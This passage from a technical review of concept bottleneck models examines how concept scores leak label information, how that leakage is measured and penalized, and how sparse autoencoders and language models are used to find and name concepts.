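To test for leakage, they removed the most important concepts and measured how fast accuracy fell, expecting a leaky model to lose accuracy slowly. On a flower dataset, a model with random concepts still had about 90% accuracy without its top 10% of concepts, while the accuracy of their own model fell fastest. The test is weak, because a model with many redundant but genuine concepts would also lose accuracy slowly.

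Despite the paper's title, the model adds up probabilities, not zeros and ones, and the class labels help train $g$. If $g$ recognizes a goldfinch, it can raise the scores of every concept on the goldfinch list, including those the photograph doesn't show. The fixed table keeps out concepts that don't belong to the class, but it can't ensure that the remaining concepts get their scores for the right reason.

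*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) instead splits the prediction into a tree of smaller decisions, such as "animal or vehicle?" followed by "which animal?", each with its own concepts. The paper compares this with an ordinary model on a task with ten kinds of object, using similarity scores between pictures and phrases. The ordinary model was 89.20% accurate with 60 phrases drawn at random from a dictionary, and two ordinary models with meaningful phrases reached about 91%, so the meaning of the concepts added only about two percentage points.

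The tree's accuracy was 76.46% with 60 random phrases and 91.59% with meaningful ones. About 7 concepts contributed to predicting each class, compared with about 57 in the ordinary models. The scores were real numbers, so the experiment doesn't test rounding, but it shows that sparse use can limit how much irrelevant concepts contribute. This protection depends on keeping concepts scarce, because the tree and the ordinary model were about equally accurate when each decision in the tree got as many random phrases as the whole ordinary model.

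### When concepts are missing

A soft CBM can make up for a missing concept through leakage, and a hard CBM can't. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no values $z$ that have no names and no labels. They used 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. Training maximizes

$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid c, z)\big]$$

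over the training examples. The first term rewards accurate named concepts. In the second, $f$ receives the true named concepts together with sampled values of $z$, so $z$ only has to supply what the named concepts leave out. This is an important difference from the spare unit that Mahinpei and colleagues tried, where the label error could also reshape the scores of the named concepts.

A user who wants an explanation in named concepts alone can switch the side channel off. A small additional network then guesses $z$ from $c$, without seeing the input, and $f$ uses the guess. Comparing predictions with and without the real side channel gives an estimate of the completeness score,

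$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

which is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts hold. In the earlier task with three random numbers, the signs of $x$ and $y$ supply half of the one bit that the label carries, so $C = 0.5$ without the third concept and 1 with it.

Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concept groups to test this. The hard model matched the label accuracy of a jointly trained soft model when the side channel was on, and did as well as a model that never had a side channel when it was off. On the bird data, the completeness score reached 1 before accuracy from the true concepts peaked. The researchers explain that a concept such as belly color can help identify a species even when the photograph doesn't show the belly. A score of 1 therefore means the concepts cover what the photograph shows about the species. The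 estimate also counts only information the side channel captures, so a poorly trained side channel would make the concepts look more complete than they are.

The models in these experiments still responded to interventions, though Koh and colleagues had worried that a model might put the whole label into such a channel and stop responding. On the hospital records, interventions worked exactly as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On the birds, they worked less well with only one or two concept groups, but the difference soon disappeared with more groups.

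The named concepts stay free of extra information, but 100 unnamed values are more than enough to encode 200 species, and a person can't read those values. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that a prediction depends on the concepts. In an extreme case from *Measuring What Matters*, a model with leakage scores of 0.0017 and 0.0000 predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

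### When concepts depend on each other

Hard CBMs can also lose accuracy when the concept set is complete. The usual $g$ predicts each concept separately, which causes errors when concepts are related. Suppose an animal in a blurry photograph has either fur or scales, each with a probability of 50%. Sampling the two concepts separately would give the animal both fur and scales a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, and these combinations never appeared in the training data for $f$. A soft label predictor can learn how to interpret a pair of 0.5s.

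The remedy that Havasi and colleagues propose is an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts one at a time and takes the earlier answers into account:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1}).$$

If the model draws 1 for "fur", the probability of "scales" drops to 0. A correction can also change concepts the model predicted earlier. When a person sets "scales" to 1, the model weights each draw by how probable scales are given the values drawn before it. Draws with fur get a weight of 0, so "fur" changes to "no".

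The table gives percentages for the hospital records and the birds. As before, a case counts as correct on concepts only if every concept is right. Both datasets have complete concept sets, and these models have no side channel.

| Model | Patients: all concepts right | Patients: label right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
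| Soft, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The autoregressive model predicted labels about as well as the best soft model, and its concept predictions were far more accurate on the bird dataset. It also performed best under intervention on both datasets, while correcting concepts quickly made the sequential and joint soft models worse.

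Some of the hard models' gains on the bird data have causes other than rounding. The ordinary hard model gets all concepts right in 68.0% of cases, compared with 48.1% for the independently trained soft model. Rounding can't explain this difference, because both models learn $g$ from the same objective. The researchers trained the hard model for 150 passes through the bird data and the soft one for 60, which may account for much of the gap. On the hospital records, both had 20 passes, and their concept accuracy is identical. The hard models also used a two-layer label predictor on the birds, while the soft models used a linear predictor.

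The autoregressive model's two accuracies on the birds, 81.4% and 81.7%, are almost the same. This would be expected if the model first predicts a species and then lists that species' attributes, which would make the concepts consistent with each other without tying them to what the photograph shows.

Predicting concepts in sequence is also slow. One pass through the hospital data took 173 seconds instead of 27, and 309 with a side channel. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) found that the autoregressive model took 15 times as long as an ordinary hard CBM to predict on the bird data. Their alternative predicts all the concepts at once. For each input, a network outputs a mean score for every concept and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the scores vary together. The model draws a set of scores from the resulting normal distribution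 and turns them into zeros and ones for $f$.

If a person corrects one concept, the others follow from the standard formula for a normal distribution. For two concepts, a change in the first score from $\mu_1$ to $\eta_1'$ moves the second to

$$\bar{\mu}_2 = \mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{21}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(\eta_1' - \mu_1).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "mostly yellow" and "yellow crown" each have a score of −1 and a variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.8. When a person reports that the bird is mostly yellow, the model raises that score to 1. The score for "yellow crown" then rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to 0.6, which raises its probability from 27% to 65%. This update is right for a yellow warbler, but it would be wrong for a male American goldfinch, which is mostly yellow with a black cap, unless the network predicted a weaker correlation for that photograph.

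Before any corrections, the new model did about as well as the alternatives. It identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 69.2% for the autoregressive model and 67.7% for an ordinary hard CBM, and it was as fast as the ordinary one. It outperformed both when a person corrected concepts, especially during the first few corrections. The autoregressive model caught up only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute the autoregressive model's late advantage to its independent training.

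They trained their own model jointly, which removes one of the two protections of a hard CBM. The label error helps shape the probabilities that the zeros and ones come from, so the small leak from the sampling example is possible again.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines this approach with a side channel. The covariance matrix also covers the unnamed variables, so correcting a named concept updates them too. This should stop the side channel from contradicting a correction, but the person making the correction can't see what else has changed.

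### Penalizing information about the input

Another approach leaves the form of the concepts alone and adds a penalty during training. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, train models to maximize

$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Z$ the network's internal activations, $C$ the concept values and $Y$ the label. The first two terms reward concepts that fit the activations and predict the label. The last one penalizes information about the input, with $\beta$ setting its weight.

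They added the penalty to several existing kinds of model. Each cell of the table shows results on the birds for the better of their two versions. The impurity score measures how much better one concept's score predicts the other concepts than the concept's true value does, so lower is better.

| Model | Label accuracy, before → after | Impurity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.7% | 4.69 → 2.00 |
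| Hard, joint | 65.0% → 65.5% | 4.31 → 2.56 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.77 → 3.58 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.7% | 3.90 → 2.72 |

Accuracy improved for every kind of model on the bird dataset, though a network without concepts reached 91.9%. On an animal dataset, the changes were small and sometimes negative. Interventions also became more reliable. The jointly trained soft model's accuracy now rose with each correction, whereas before it had dipped partway through.

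The impurity scores are harder to interpret. The independently trained hard model should have no leakage, yet its score of 3.77 is not far below the soft model's 4.69. Parisini and colleagues had already found that this score is well above zero for hard CBMs, varies a lot across repeated calculations for the same model, and doesn't measure leakage about the label. The large drop for the soft model probably reflects a real change, but the score can't show how much leakage remains.

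Galliamov and colleagues also estimated how much information about the image the concepts retained. The penalty should reduce this information, but in some cases the ordinary CBMs retained less than the models with the penalty. The researchers suggest that ordinary CBMs discard useful information along with useless information, and that their own models do better because the concepts hold more information about the label. But concept scores are leaking if they reveal more about the label than the true concepts do, and the term $I(C; Y)$ rewards label information without limiting it to what the true concepts contain.

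## Do the displayed concepts explain the prediction faithfully?

Parisini and colleagues trained two models on 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of simple solid objects. Both models got every concept and every label right. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should change nothing in a model that already predicts them correctly. One model still got every label right, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33%.

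The failing model displayed the correct concepts, but its label predictor relied on the exact values of the scores, so replacing a score such as 0.97 with 1 removed information the predictor used. The two models' accuracies were too similar to tell them apart, but in joint training the failing model had a concept weight $\lambda$ of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the model that did not fail.

The researchers turn this test into an intervention score:

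$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{true}}.$$

$A_{\text{true}}$ is the model's label accuracy when all its concepts are set to their true values. $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained on the true values. The two models above score 0.000 and 0.674. Comparing with $A_{\text{ref}}$ keeps weaknesses other than leakage out of the score. On one nonlinear task, for example, a linear label predictor reached only 69% accuracy even when trained on the true concepts, which leakage doesn't explain.

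A high score proves that a model leaks, but a model can also leak and score zero. Suppose a model lacks an important concept and reaches 99% accuracy by leaking the missing information. When it is given the true concepts, its accuracy falls to 75%. If no predictor could do better with those concepts, the score is zero, even though the model's ordinary predictions depended heavily on leakage.

### Measuring the extra information

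Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure leakage in the concept scores themselves. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the extra information that a concept score carries about the label, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for a pair of concepts, where $r$ is the information that two quantities share, relative to their own uncertainty:

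$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad r(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

Each leakage score runs from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and concept pairs. If a concept score carries less information than the true concept, the model has learned the concept badly, and the formula counts this as zero leakage.

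In the earlier example, the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. Suppose the four cases (neither concept, only the first, only the second, both) are equally common. The first concept's true value then gives no information about the label or the second concept. But its distorted score was different in each case (0.05, 0.95, 0.45 or 0.55), so that score alone determines both. CTL and ICL are therefore both 1, the maximum, although every score is on the correct side of 0.5.

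The researchers checked the measures by training models with different amounts of concept supervision and correlating each measure with the intervention score. The table includes the impurity score, the older measure that stays well above zero even for hard CBMs. The artificial datasets come in two versions, with weakly or strongly related concepts.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Impurity score |
|---|---|---|---|
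| Three numbers, weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three numbers, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, weakly related | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Solid shapes, weakly related | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Solid shapes, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

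The correlation with the intervention score is statistically significant on all eight datasets for CTL, on five for ICL and on three for the impurity score. CTL accounts for about half of the variation in the intervention score on the birds (a correlation of 0.72) and about a quarter on the skin lesions (0.49).

This is good evidence that the new measures detect the leakage that interventions reveal, but it can't show that they also detect the leakage that interventions miss, which was a reason for inventing them. CTL also measures only one concept at a time. In the cat-and-dog example, the difference between the fur and tail scores identified the animal. If both scores also rose and fell with the lighting, neither would reveal much alone and CTL would be low, but a label predictor could still identify the animal by subtracting one score from the other.

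### Corrections to concept embeddings

A concept embedding model passes a vector for each concept to the label predictor, so neither test carries over directly. The bias in an information estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a single true value from the estimate for a 16-number vector would be misleading. Parisini and colleagues instead compared embedding models with each other. Models whose vectors contained more information about the label predicted it more accurately, but concept accuracy had no such relationship with label accuracy.

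Embedding models often respond well to corrections, but this may be partly due to an effect called alignment leakage. When a person confirms that a bird has a red bill, the model switches to its "present" vector for that concept. Because training includes such corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the species into whichever vector a correction would select. Confirming the bill color can then also give the model other information from the photograph that the person didn't supply.

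The researchers tested for this by comparing how much information about the label the two kinds of vector contain. The vectors that a correction would select contained more on the three-number task and the bird dataset, but not on the other three datasets. The difference was larger in models trained with more corrections. On the three-number and bird datasets at least, an improvement after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

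### Low leakage without faithfulness

*Measuring What Matters* tests concept models on pictures of fictional robots, each either a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The researchers wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, so they know exactly which concepts matter. They gave the models an imperfect list of 12 concepts. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the list contains only six specific foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots have a shape that isn't on it.

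The table shows this list's leakage scores from one training run, and the accuracy before and after perfect corrections, averaged over ten runs. The energy-based model learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy, no corrections | Up to one concept corrected | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
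| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |

Until someone intervenes, the energy-based model predicts the label from the image and doesn't use its concepts. When the researchers retrained it without the concept terms in its objective, its accuracy without corrections rose by about 8 points. A person who reads its concepts as the reasons for its prediction is reading the output of a separate classifier. Its concept scores have no extra information because the label never had to pass through them, which is why the model looks the most trustworthy of the four when judged by leakage.

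Comparing accuracy before and after correcting every concept doesn't reveal the problem either, because accuracy rises by 10 points. The model switches to predicting from concept values as soon as a person changes a concept, so the rise doesn't show whether the original prediction depended on those values. The small drop in accuracy after the first correction is a better clue.

High leakage can mislead in the opposite direction, because CTL and ICL measure the information that a representation contains, while faithfulness depends on the information that the prediction uses. A simple classifier could recover the missing information about pointy and flat feet from the embedding model's vectors, with over 99% accuracy for the foot shapes that weren't on the list. But a classifier that had learned from the listed shapes got only 30% to 90% right on the unlisted ones, depending on the training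 run. The vectors evidently encode unlisted feet differently, and the model's own label predictor made little use of this information.

A placebo correction tests more directly whether the prediction uses the displayed concepts. The researchers took each model's own answer to a concept, rounded it to yes or no, and entered it as if a person had supplied it. This adds no knowledge, so if accuracy falls, the prediction must have depended on something besides the yes-or-no answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots on which they intervened. In the last row, a vision-language model supplied the concept labels for the same list.

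| Model | Its own answers entered | True values entered |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embeddings | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic CBM | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based model | −6.0 | +3.5 |
| Label-free CBM | −11.3 | −14.7 |

The ordinary CBM loses no accuracy, so the extra information that CTL found in its scores apparently didn't affect its predictions. The energy-based model does lose accuracy, so this test reveals a problem that the leakage scores didn't. The difference between the two columns is the accuracy gained by using the correct values instead of the model's own answers. The embedding model gains 27 points, almost as much as the ordinary CBM. Its predictions therefore respond to the concepts, but they also depend heavily on other information. The label-free CBM is slightly less accurate with the correct values than with its own answers.

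The researchers also corrected concepts on photographs of 25 bird species. A label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when they set all its concepts to their true values, while the accuracy of a CBM with human-annotated concepts rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from one training run, and the individual bird annotations are noisy. On skin lesions, both kinds of model began at about 69%. Correcting every concept raised the model with clinicians' concepts to 83.8%. The label-free model fell to 60.0% when the researchers corrected at most two concepts, and was at 68.8% when they corrected all of them.

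### What keeping other information out costs

Almudévar and colleagues argue that none of this should be surprising, because standard training never restricts a representation to its concept. To test this, they chose properties of an image that aren't among the model's concepts and measured how much of the uncertainty about each property the representation removes, beyond what the true concepts already explain:

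$$\frac{I(N; Z \mid C)}{H(N)},$$

where $N$ is the unlisted property and $Z$ the representation.

Orientation was one such property in the solid-shapes data, and it had no bearing on the label. A network without concepts removed 43% of the uncertainty about it, concept embeddings 41% and a CBM 21%. The models therefore keep information even when it helps with neither the concepts nor the task. With the researchers' proposed penalty, the figure was 0%.

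The penalty also removes information that the label depends on. The table shows label accuracy in percent for an ordinary CBM and for the model with the strongest penalty. It also shows the share of uncertainty each model removed about unlisted properties that are relevant to the label.

| Dataset | Label accuracy, CBM → penalty | Unlisted information, CBM → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 99.9 → 24.9 | 28.1 → 0.0 |
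| Solid shapes | 100.0 → 30.1 | 18.1 → 0.0 |
| Ten kinds of object | 73.8 → 70.5 | 18.5 → 17.6 |
| Birds | 77.6 → 73.5 | 3.8 → 2.4 |
| Animals | 91.1 → 88.7 | 1.4 → 0.7 |

Almudévar and colleagues say that the loss of accuracy isn't a defect, because concept accuracy hardly changes (from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds) and the predictions rely less on hidden information. This is convincing for the solid shapes, where the listed concepts carry little information about the label, so an ordinary CBM that scores 100% must be using other information. The penalty achieves much less on real photographs. For the ten kinds of object, it lowers accuracy by three points and leaves nearly all of the unlisted information in place.

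They also object to how people correct ordinary CBMs. If a unit's value encodes other information along with the bill color, a person who knows the bill is red still doesn't know what number to enter. The usual choice, the 95th percentile of the unit's values, overwrites the other information too. With the penalty, the unit has a fixed target for "yes", which the person can enter.

### The case for benign leakage

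Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't consider a model successful if its accuracy falls from 100% to 30%. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. People also tend to choose accuracy over interpretability. A useful model must therefore get some information about the task label from outside its concepts, and he argues that researchers should control this leakage rather than eliminate it.

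He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split the representation of concept $i$ into $\bar{C}_i$, the part that a correction changes, and $R_i$, everything else, and write $R$ for all the leftover parts together. Sufficiency requires the leftover parts to hold whatever the concepts leave out:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Localization requires each concept to keep its own contribution to the label:

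$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where the subscript $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$.

Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of bill (red or not) and chest (striped or not), and "red bill" is the model's only concept. If the unnamed units encode the stripes, sufficiency and localization both hold, because the bill and the stripes each supply one of the two bits needed to identify the species. If the unnamed units encode the species itself, sufficiency holds but localization fails. The bill then adds no information, so the label predictor can work without using it even while the screen correctly displays "red bill".

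To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty $L_{\text{int}}$, the label error that remains when all the true concepts are put in. With the best possible label predictor, this error is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The data fix the first term, so training can reduce the error only by raising the second term, sufficiency. But the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two versions of the four-species model, because both have an error of zero. The bill leaves no uncertainty when combined with either the stripes or the species.

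Something else must therefore produce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the concept where the correction puts it is simpler than encoding it a second time. In support, he trained an ordinary network with $L_{\text{int}}$ but without any objective for predicting concepts, treating 22 of its units as concepts and overwriting them with the true values during training. The network became responsive to corrections, and the units came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81. This is suggestive, but he notes that optimizing localization directly is likely intractable when the representations have many dimensions, so the localization condition remains largely untested.

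### Similar weights and 500 unnamed units

His main evidence is the earlier bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units, which he trained with this penalty. This leaky model classified 73.31% of the birds correctly, versus 47.61% for the non-leaky model. The two shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights per species, close to the 4.45 shared by two non-leaky models. They also predicted the concepts about equally well (AUROC 0.937 and 0.939), and the leaky model responded better to corrections. He argues that if the non-leaky model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too.

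The overlap is informative, because the 500 unnamed units could have filled the top five places for every species, and they rarely did.

A unit's effect on a prediction is its weight times its value, and nothing restricts the values of the unnamed units. If training made one of these units' values ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, every prediction would stay the same, but the unit would drop in the ranking by weight. Small weights can also add up. If the top five concepts each have a weight of 1 and a value of 1, they contribute 5 to a species' score, while 500 units that each have a weight of 0.02 and a value of 1 contribute 10. The contributions of real units may partly cancel out, but readers can't tell from a list of the largest weights.

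The corrections are evidence that the named concepts affect the prediction, but they also show that other information affects it. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the non-leaky one with all 22 concepts corrected. Both have linear label predictors, so the difference must come from information outside the true values of the 22 concepts. The intervention score would not reveal this, because a model that exceeds the reference accuracy gets a negative score.

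Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, set a standard that makes the disagreement more precise. They call a label conditionally interpretable given a set of concepts if nothing else in the input adds information about it:

$$I(Y; X_j \mid C_1, \ldots, C_K) = 0$$

for every input feature $X_j$ outside the set. If $Y$ is the model's prediction, the 22 concepts don't meet this standard for the leaky model. Two photographs can have the same 22 values and get different species, and the displayed concepts can't explain why.

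Barbiero and colleagues also treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They call a model interpretable to a person if the person, reasoning from a translation of the same inputs, reaches the same results as the model, and partly interpretable if this works for only some inputs. For the bird model, one could measure the degree by replacing each of the 500 unnamed values with its average and counting how many predictions change. Neither the weight overlap nor the accuracy after corrections measures this.

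Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a leaky model. But he argues that with an incomplete concept set, a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either, so the leaky one offers the same partial explanation with much better accuracy. However, explaining a prediction is different from explaining the true label. Even if twenty-two concepts don't explain why a bird is a particular kind of sparrow, they can completely explain why a model with hard concepts classified it as one, rightly or wrongly, because its prediction depends only on those concepts.

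Which model is better depends on what a person needs the concepts for. Someone who mainly wants the right answer, and a way to add what they know, has good reason to prefer the model with 73% accuracy to the one with 48%. But justifying or contesting a particular decision requires knowing whether the displayed concepts produced it, and similar weights aren't enough to show that. Havasi and colleagues' side channel is a compromise, since a user can switch it off and see what the model predicts from the named concepts alone.

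### Correcting only some of the concepts

A model with benign leakage has a weakness even as a tool for correction, because the penalty $L_{\text{int}}$ applies when every concept has its true value, but a person who uses a model with 50 concepts will probably correct two or three. Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call a correction harmful if it raises the average label error above its level with no corrections.

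A correct value can do this if the unnamed units have learned to compensate for a concept that the network often gets wrong. Suppose species A and B both have red bills, but species A lives in deep shade, where the network misses the color. An unnamed unit $u$ picks up the silhouette of A instead. With $b$ for "red bill" and invented weights, the scores are

$$\text{A} = 2u + 0.5b, \qquad \text{B} = 3b.$$

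For a photograph of A with $u = 0.9$ and $b = 0$, the scores for A and B are 1.8 and 0, and the model correctly predicts A. A person then notices the red bill and sets $b$ to 1. The scores become 2.3 and 3, and the model switches to B. The correction created a combination of values that was rare in training.

Verghese and colleagues prove that sufficiency and localization don't prevent such harm. For any error rate $p$ below one half and any number $n$, they construct a case in which the model gets a concept wrong with probability $p$, localization holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only

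$$h(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Correcting the concept still raises the expected squared error by at least $np$. With $p = 0.01$, the shortfall is 0.08 bits, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large. Leakage can therefore meet Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign even when correcting the concept increases the error without limit. This doesn't contradict his original argument, which presented the two conditions as necessary for a model that is both accurate and correctable, and said that no property of the representation alone could guarantee good corrections.

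The researchers trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders to see how often harm occurs in practice. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Corrections did more harm when the concept set contained less information about the species.

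They then added a penalty for every single correction that makes things worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the label error after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is one more concept. Training samples the sets at random, because 50 concepts have far too many combinations to try. With both penalties, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in error along an order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Half of the orders are still harmful by this definition, though by very little on average. Individual birds can fare much worse than the average.

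Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The new penalty changes the label predictor and the unnamed units so that they work better when only some concepts have been corrected. It doesn't act directly on the concept predictions. With the penalty, a person can correct the model more safely but still can't see what the unnamed units contributed to the prediction.

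## Do sparse autoencoders turn dense representations into concepts that people can check?

Concept bottleneck models usually start from a list of named concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits the internal activations of a trained network into parts that people then try to name.

People can rarely name what a single unit in a network represents, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a common explanation, in which a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space and stores far more concepts than it has units by letting the directions overlap slightly. If each input contains only a few concepts, an algorithm that looks for sparse combinations of directions should be able to recover the directions.

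### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a code $z$, which is usually much longer, and the decoder tries to rebuild $a$ from the code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Each number in $z$ is the value of one unit, and the units together form the dictionary. ReLU sets negative values to 0, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned constants. Training needs no labels. It minimizes

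$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the values of all the units. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to 0.

Suppose that the activation vector is $a = (1.2, 1.6)$ and the dictionary has four units. Each unit uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and all constants are 0.

| Unit | Direction | Encoder score | After ReLU | Only the largest kept |
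|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder uses the last column to compute 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the original vector exactly. Units 1 and 2 could also rebuild the vector without unit 3, but their values add up to 2.8 instead of 2.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss would be 0.28 instead of 0.20, so the penalty favors using unit 3 alone.

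The TopK method keeps only the $K$ largest values, as in the last column, and needs no penalty. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three other designs. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more units than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit and sets any value below it to 0. In the example, a threshold of 1.8 would also leave only unit 3. Matryoshka SAEs learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

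### Judging a unit by its examples

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is sparse only in how many units are active for a given input, and the rule for computing each unit is dense. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 units on activations from CLIP's image network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the activation vector. Those numbers have no names, so a person can't go through the weights one by one as with a feature list. The units' values are also real numbers, so the concepts are soft.

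People therefore judge a unit by the examples that activate it. A dictionary usually has too many units for people to check this way, so researchers use a language model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Position*. The language model receives some texts for which the unit's value is high and some for which it is low, and it describes what the high-value texts have in common. It then labels other texts according to that description, and the researchers measure how often its labels agree with the unit's values.

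A name produced this way can be wrong in ways the examples don't reveal. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 name units in a network that classifies skin lesions, using pictures with the part that activated the unit highlighted. Some units linked to ordinary moles got names about skin tone. The researchers suspect that the highlighting slightly changed how the skin around the mole looked, and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change.

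### Bottlenecks built from the units

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) were early to use SAE units as the concepts of a bottleneck model. They trained an SAE on CLIP activations from a large general collection of pictures. CLIP gives pictures and text comparable vectors, so they named each unit after the word, from the 20,000 most frequent in English, whose vector was closest to the unit's decoder direction. They then trained a linear classifier, with a penalty on its weights, to predict the label from the units' values.

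On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this model was 72.9% accurate with one version of CLIP and 79.5% with a larger one. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained directly on the activations) reached 73.3% and 80.2%. The small drop in accuracy is weak evidence about the quality of the concepts, because an SAE learns to preserve the activations, and a classifier with enough units can use the preserved information regardless of the units' names.

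The names given to SAE units depend heavily on the vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues removed the word "bridge" from it, two units that had both been named "bridge" became "prague" and "lisbon". People who looked at the pictures that activated each unit most strongly found SAE units more consistent than CLIP's own units, but units whose direction was far from every word often matched no consistent concept.

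De Santis and colleagues consider a unit's name "only a hypothesis", so their Mechanistic CBM doesn't use the units' values as concepts. Its SAE works on a network already trained for the task, and the units serve only to suggest what the concepts should be:

1. GPT-4.1 names each unit from 10 pictures that activate it and 10 that don't.
2. The researchers merge units whose names mean nearly the same thing.
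3. GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 pictures for each concept as showing it or not. Half of them activate the original unit.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from its scores.

This produced 278 concepts for the CUB birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and labelling each concept cost about $0.16.

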